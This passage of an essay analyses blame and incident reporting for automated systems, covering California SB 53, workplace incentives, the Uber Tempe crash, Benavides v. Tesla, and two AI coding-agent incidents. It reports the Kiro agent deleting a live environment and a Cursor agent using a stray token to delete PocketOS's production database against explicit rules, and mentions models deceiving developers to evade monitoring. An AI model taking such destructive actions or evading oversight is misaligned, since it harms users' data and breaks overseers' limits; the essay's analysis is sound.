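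California's law is slightly broader. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report such a case within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. But if a developer loses control of a model without deception, the law requires a report only if somebody is injured or killed, or the harm reaches the catastrophic scale the law defines.

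Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, though older high-risk industries have such systems. Researchers tend to favour a broader definition of "incident" that includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses such a definition, as does the public AI Incident Database.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a harm-only rule could leave out. Of 336 public records in which an AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the others are demonstrations by researchers rather than near misses, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

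For now, companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required OpenAI to report its models' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but that the law may not cover future incidents. The European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

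None of these rules would apply to Ruth's employer, which uses an agent but doesn't develop one. They also wouldn't reveal Omar's approval.

### Reviewing a success that was only luck

When an audit finds Omar's approval, the company should review it exactly as it would have if the data had been lost. Unchecked changes work 98% of the time, and the reviewer who judged the file without knowing the result has already taken that into account. Omar will probably point out that his change worked, but this shouldn't alter the review.

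If Omar had a good reason to skip the check, such as a failing database that needed immediate repair, reviewers should credit him for the decision. Without such a reason, he should get the same response as Ruth, whether that is coaching or a warning.

Bonuses based on results can undo the effect of fair reviews. Suppose engineers receive $300 for each change that works. Checking the backup raises the chance of getting the bonus from 98% to 99.8%, which is worth $5.40 to the engineer. If the check takes two hours, few engineers would do it for the money. If the company instead paid the $300 only when the log showed a check, regardless of what happened to the data, engineers who skipped the check would lose the whole bonus. Some would then record checks they hadn't made, so the company would still need audits.

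Awards for the best performer can be worse than bonuses because they pick out extreme results. Imagine a company with 100 engineers. Eighty always check the AI's actions before approving them, and each completes 50 changes a year. The other 20 never check, and the time they save lets each complete 125. The company gives a prize to whoever completes the most changes without losing any data.

Each of the 20 careless engineers has only an 8% chance of getting through the year without a loss. But there is an 81% chance that at least one of them does, in which case a careless engineer wins, because no careful engineer can complete 125 changes. Colleagues will then ask the winner how to work so fast, even though the 20 careless engineers together will cause about 50 losses on average.

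## Real incidents taken through the steps

Real cases are harder to judge than Ruth's or Omar's, because people dispute the facts and most of the people describing them have something to lose. In each of these four incidents, someone let an automated system act and had some power to stop or restrict it. No public evidence shows that anyone approved the specific action that did the harm, so these cases are closer to standing permission than to clicking "approve" on a single request.

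### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The times below come from the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

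| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| about 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

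Vasquez knew what she was supposed to do. Uber's training course lasted at least three weeks and covered jaywalking pedestrians, and the company banned operators from using phones. She had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times.

Vasquez also had real control. The alert came too late to help, but the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads.

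It is less certain what Vasquez was looking at. Her account streamed a television show throughout the drive, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, but the phone was out of the camera's view. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). It is therefore an inference that she was watching the show. If her lawyers were right, Uber may share more of the blame for the distraction, but either way she wasn't watching the road.

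Uber had made the car depend heavily on the operator's attention. Its software didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's past movements each time it reclassified the object. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the video.

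The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

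Hindsight could have influenced these findings, but at least one warning came before the crash. On 13 March, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in each car, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

Prosecutors treated the company and the operator differently. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so we can't tell from her letter whether she thought the company had been careful or thought the law didn't cover its conduct. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

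A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, but after Uber removed the second operator, she also had to record unusual events on the tablet.

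*Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, an earlier court filing by Kratter and Morrison, argued that the grand jury should have compared Vasquez with other people monitoring automated cars instead of with ordinary drivers. That seems the right comparison, because the NTSB found that people are very poor at watching a machine for failures. But that finding is a much better excuse for a wandering mind than for looking down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The case therefore only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have prevented the death, but she was the only one to face a criminal penalty for it.

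### If nobody had crossed the road

We know roughly what would have happened if nobody had crossed, because Vasquez had already driven the same stretch that night. About 23 minutes before the crash, she looked down there for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing happened because nobody was in the way. That was roughly five times as long as she looked down just before hitting Herzberg, and long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel about a third of a mile.

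If Herzberg had not been crossing the road, Vasquez would probably have finished her shift and come back for the next one. Investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed video of her. In late 2017, the company gave her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

If Uber had checked the video, it would probably have retrained or fired the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. One of the fired operators had reported himself for taking a photo at a red light, and the video showed that he had kept typing after the car moved off. So Uber sometimes punished carelessness that harmed nobody, but it seldom looked for it. Firing someone who reported himself gave his colleagues a reason to keep quiet.

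If nobody had been at risk, there would have been no criminal case. Negligent homicide requires a death, and endangerment in Arizona requires recklessly putting another person at substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez admitted endangerment, which does not require a death, but the prosecution began because someone had died.

Chance mattered much less for Uber than for Vasquez. On any one trip, a pedestrian was unlikely to cross in front of the car. When the city counted people along that stretch a few months later, it found 66 pedestrians in 24 hours, and a nearby concert had probably raised the number. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks. A company that runs so many trips with software that can't anticipate such people, and rarely checks its operators, should expect that someone will eventually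 cross in front of a car while its operator isn't watching.

The NTSB criticized decisions Uber made before the crash, and its criticisms would have been just as valid if the car had not hit Herzberg. Uber acted on many of them only after the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second operator back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away.

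### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

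McGee knew that he had taken his eyes off the road, and he could have stopped the car instead of reaching for the phone. Tesla argued that he was entirely at fault (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had misled people, partly through the name "Autopilot" (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). The dropped phone and the speed are well established, but we can only infer how much the name affected what McGee did, since he might have reached for the phone in any car.

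On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving most of the responsibility with McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the damages against Tesla were:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
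| Total | $242.6 million |

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict. In February 2026 she refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. U.S. Chamber (2026), the business lobby's case page, last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

Several groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only the $42.6 million in the table as compensation, the limit would be about $128 million.

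Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues against the punitive damages on the ground that the jury held the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. It also claims that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The first argument is weak because McGee could be mainly to blame for this crash and Tesla could still deserve punishment for how it designed and described a product it sold to many people. The second matters more, because if Tesla's conduct wasn't bad enough to punish, McGee's share of the fault makes no difference.

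Two people happened to be beside the SUV that McGee hit. Had nobody been there, he would have been just as careless, and Tesla would have sold him the same car under the same name, but there would have been no death to compensate and almost certainly no $200 million award. The jury divided fault according to what McGee and Tesla had done, but the result brought them to court and determined the amount of compensation. Compensation normally depends on the result. This is harder to defend for the punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of the total, because they are supposed to depend on Tesla's conduct.

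### Amazon's Kiro agent

In December 2025, an outage that the Financial Times put at 13 hours affected Cost Explorer, the tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem, and it chose to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One source said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

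Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the outage affected one service in one region, that no customers had asked about it, and that a second outage reported by the newspaper had not affected AWS. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that users configure what it may do.

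Both sides agree that there was an outage and that an engineer was using an AI tool. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon hasn't publicly established whether the engineer approved the deletion, approved a vaguer plan or had told Kiro to stop asking. It would be unfair to conclude from "user error" that the engineer read a request to delete the environment and approved it.

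The phrase also doesn't identify the user. If the engineer knew how broad the permissions were and let Kiro work unwatched, the engineer deserves some of the blame. If a colleague had set up the role wrongly and the engineer had no reason to suspect it, the colleague, or whoever let one person change a live system without review, made the main error. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to such systems, which suggests the earlier process was too weak.

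Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. That is true of the permissions, since a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But if the newspaper's account is right, a person might well have chosen a less drastic repair. The outage would then have required both an overly broad role and a bad choice by the agent, so blaming the role doesn't rule out blaming the choice.

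Amazon both developed the agent and employed the engineer, so it had an obvious commercial reason to prefer an explanation that blamed permissions. But it deserves some credit for its response. It says it added safeguards because it wanted to learn from the event, not because the event had a big impact. If so, it was responding to the weakness in its process rather than the size of the loss. The public argument over blame began only when the press reported the outage.

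### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a token (a stored key that gives software access to an account) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the deletion took nine seconds.

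Jer Crane, the founder, says he had created the token only to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete data. He had given the agent explicit safety rules, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model will usually produce a plausible explanation when someone asks for one.

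Railway confirmed the main facts. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the broadest access Railway offers. Crane complained that every token had this much access. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

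Amazon and Crane both described a permissions problem, but Amazon, which makes the agent, blamed the user's settings, while Crane, a user, blamed Cursor and Railway. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. The broken rules are a reason to ask Cursor and Anthropic for an explanation, and the access is a reason to ask Crane and Railway for one.

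### What standing permission leaves a person answerable for

Crane never approved the deletion, so he has to answer instead for the terms on which he let the agent work, including what he told it, what it could access and how he would recover if something went wrong.

His instructions seem to have been reasonable. He had prohibited destructive actions, and the agent took one anyway. It is less clear whether he handled access reasonably. Leaving a long-lived token where the agent could read it was risky, but given Railway's own account, it is partly excusable that he didn't know how powerful the token was. He could still have checked, and a company that holds other businesses' bookings has good reason to find out what its tokens can do.

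Backups are the weakest part of his defence. His most recent recoverable copy was three months old, and he himself quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation. A tired employee could have caused the same loss with a mistaken command. If a daily copy with another provider cost $100 a month, PocketOS could have spent $300 to reduce three months of missing bookings to one day. Since its customers would bear much of the harm, that looks well worth the price, whether or not the company used an AI agent.

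The terms of a permission can vary a lot. Vasquez's job was to watch the car throughout, so looking away broke the terms on which Uber let it drive. The Amazon engineer may have been free to let Kiro work alone. In that case, the engineer would have to answer for the choice of task and for any excessive permissions they knew about, and Amazon would have to explain why the role came with such broad permissions.

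On the Saturday after the deletion, PocketOS's customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that Railway's response appalled him and that he had contacted lawyers. By Monday, Railway had recovered the data, and he posted that he had "always LOVED" its tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

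Relief probably explains much of why his tone changed, and Railway had earned some goodwill by getting the data back. But the recovery didn't change what anyone had done on Friday. The agent had still broken its rules, Railway had let a single command delete a customer's database without delay, and Crane had gone three months without a separate backup.
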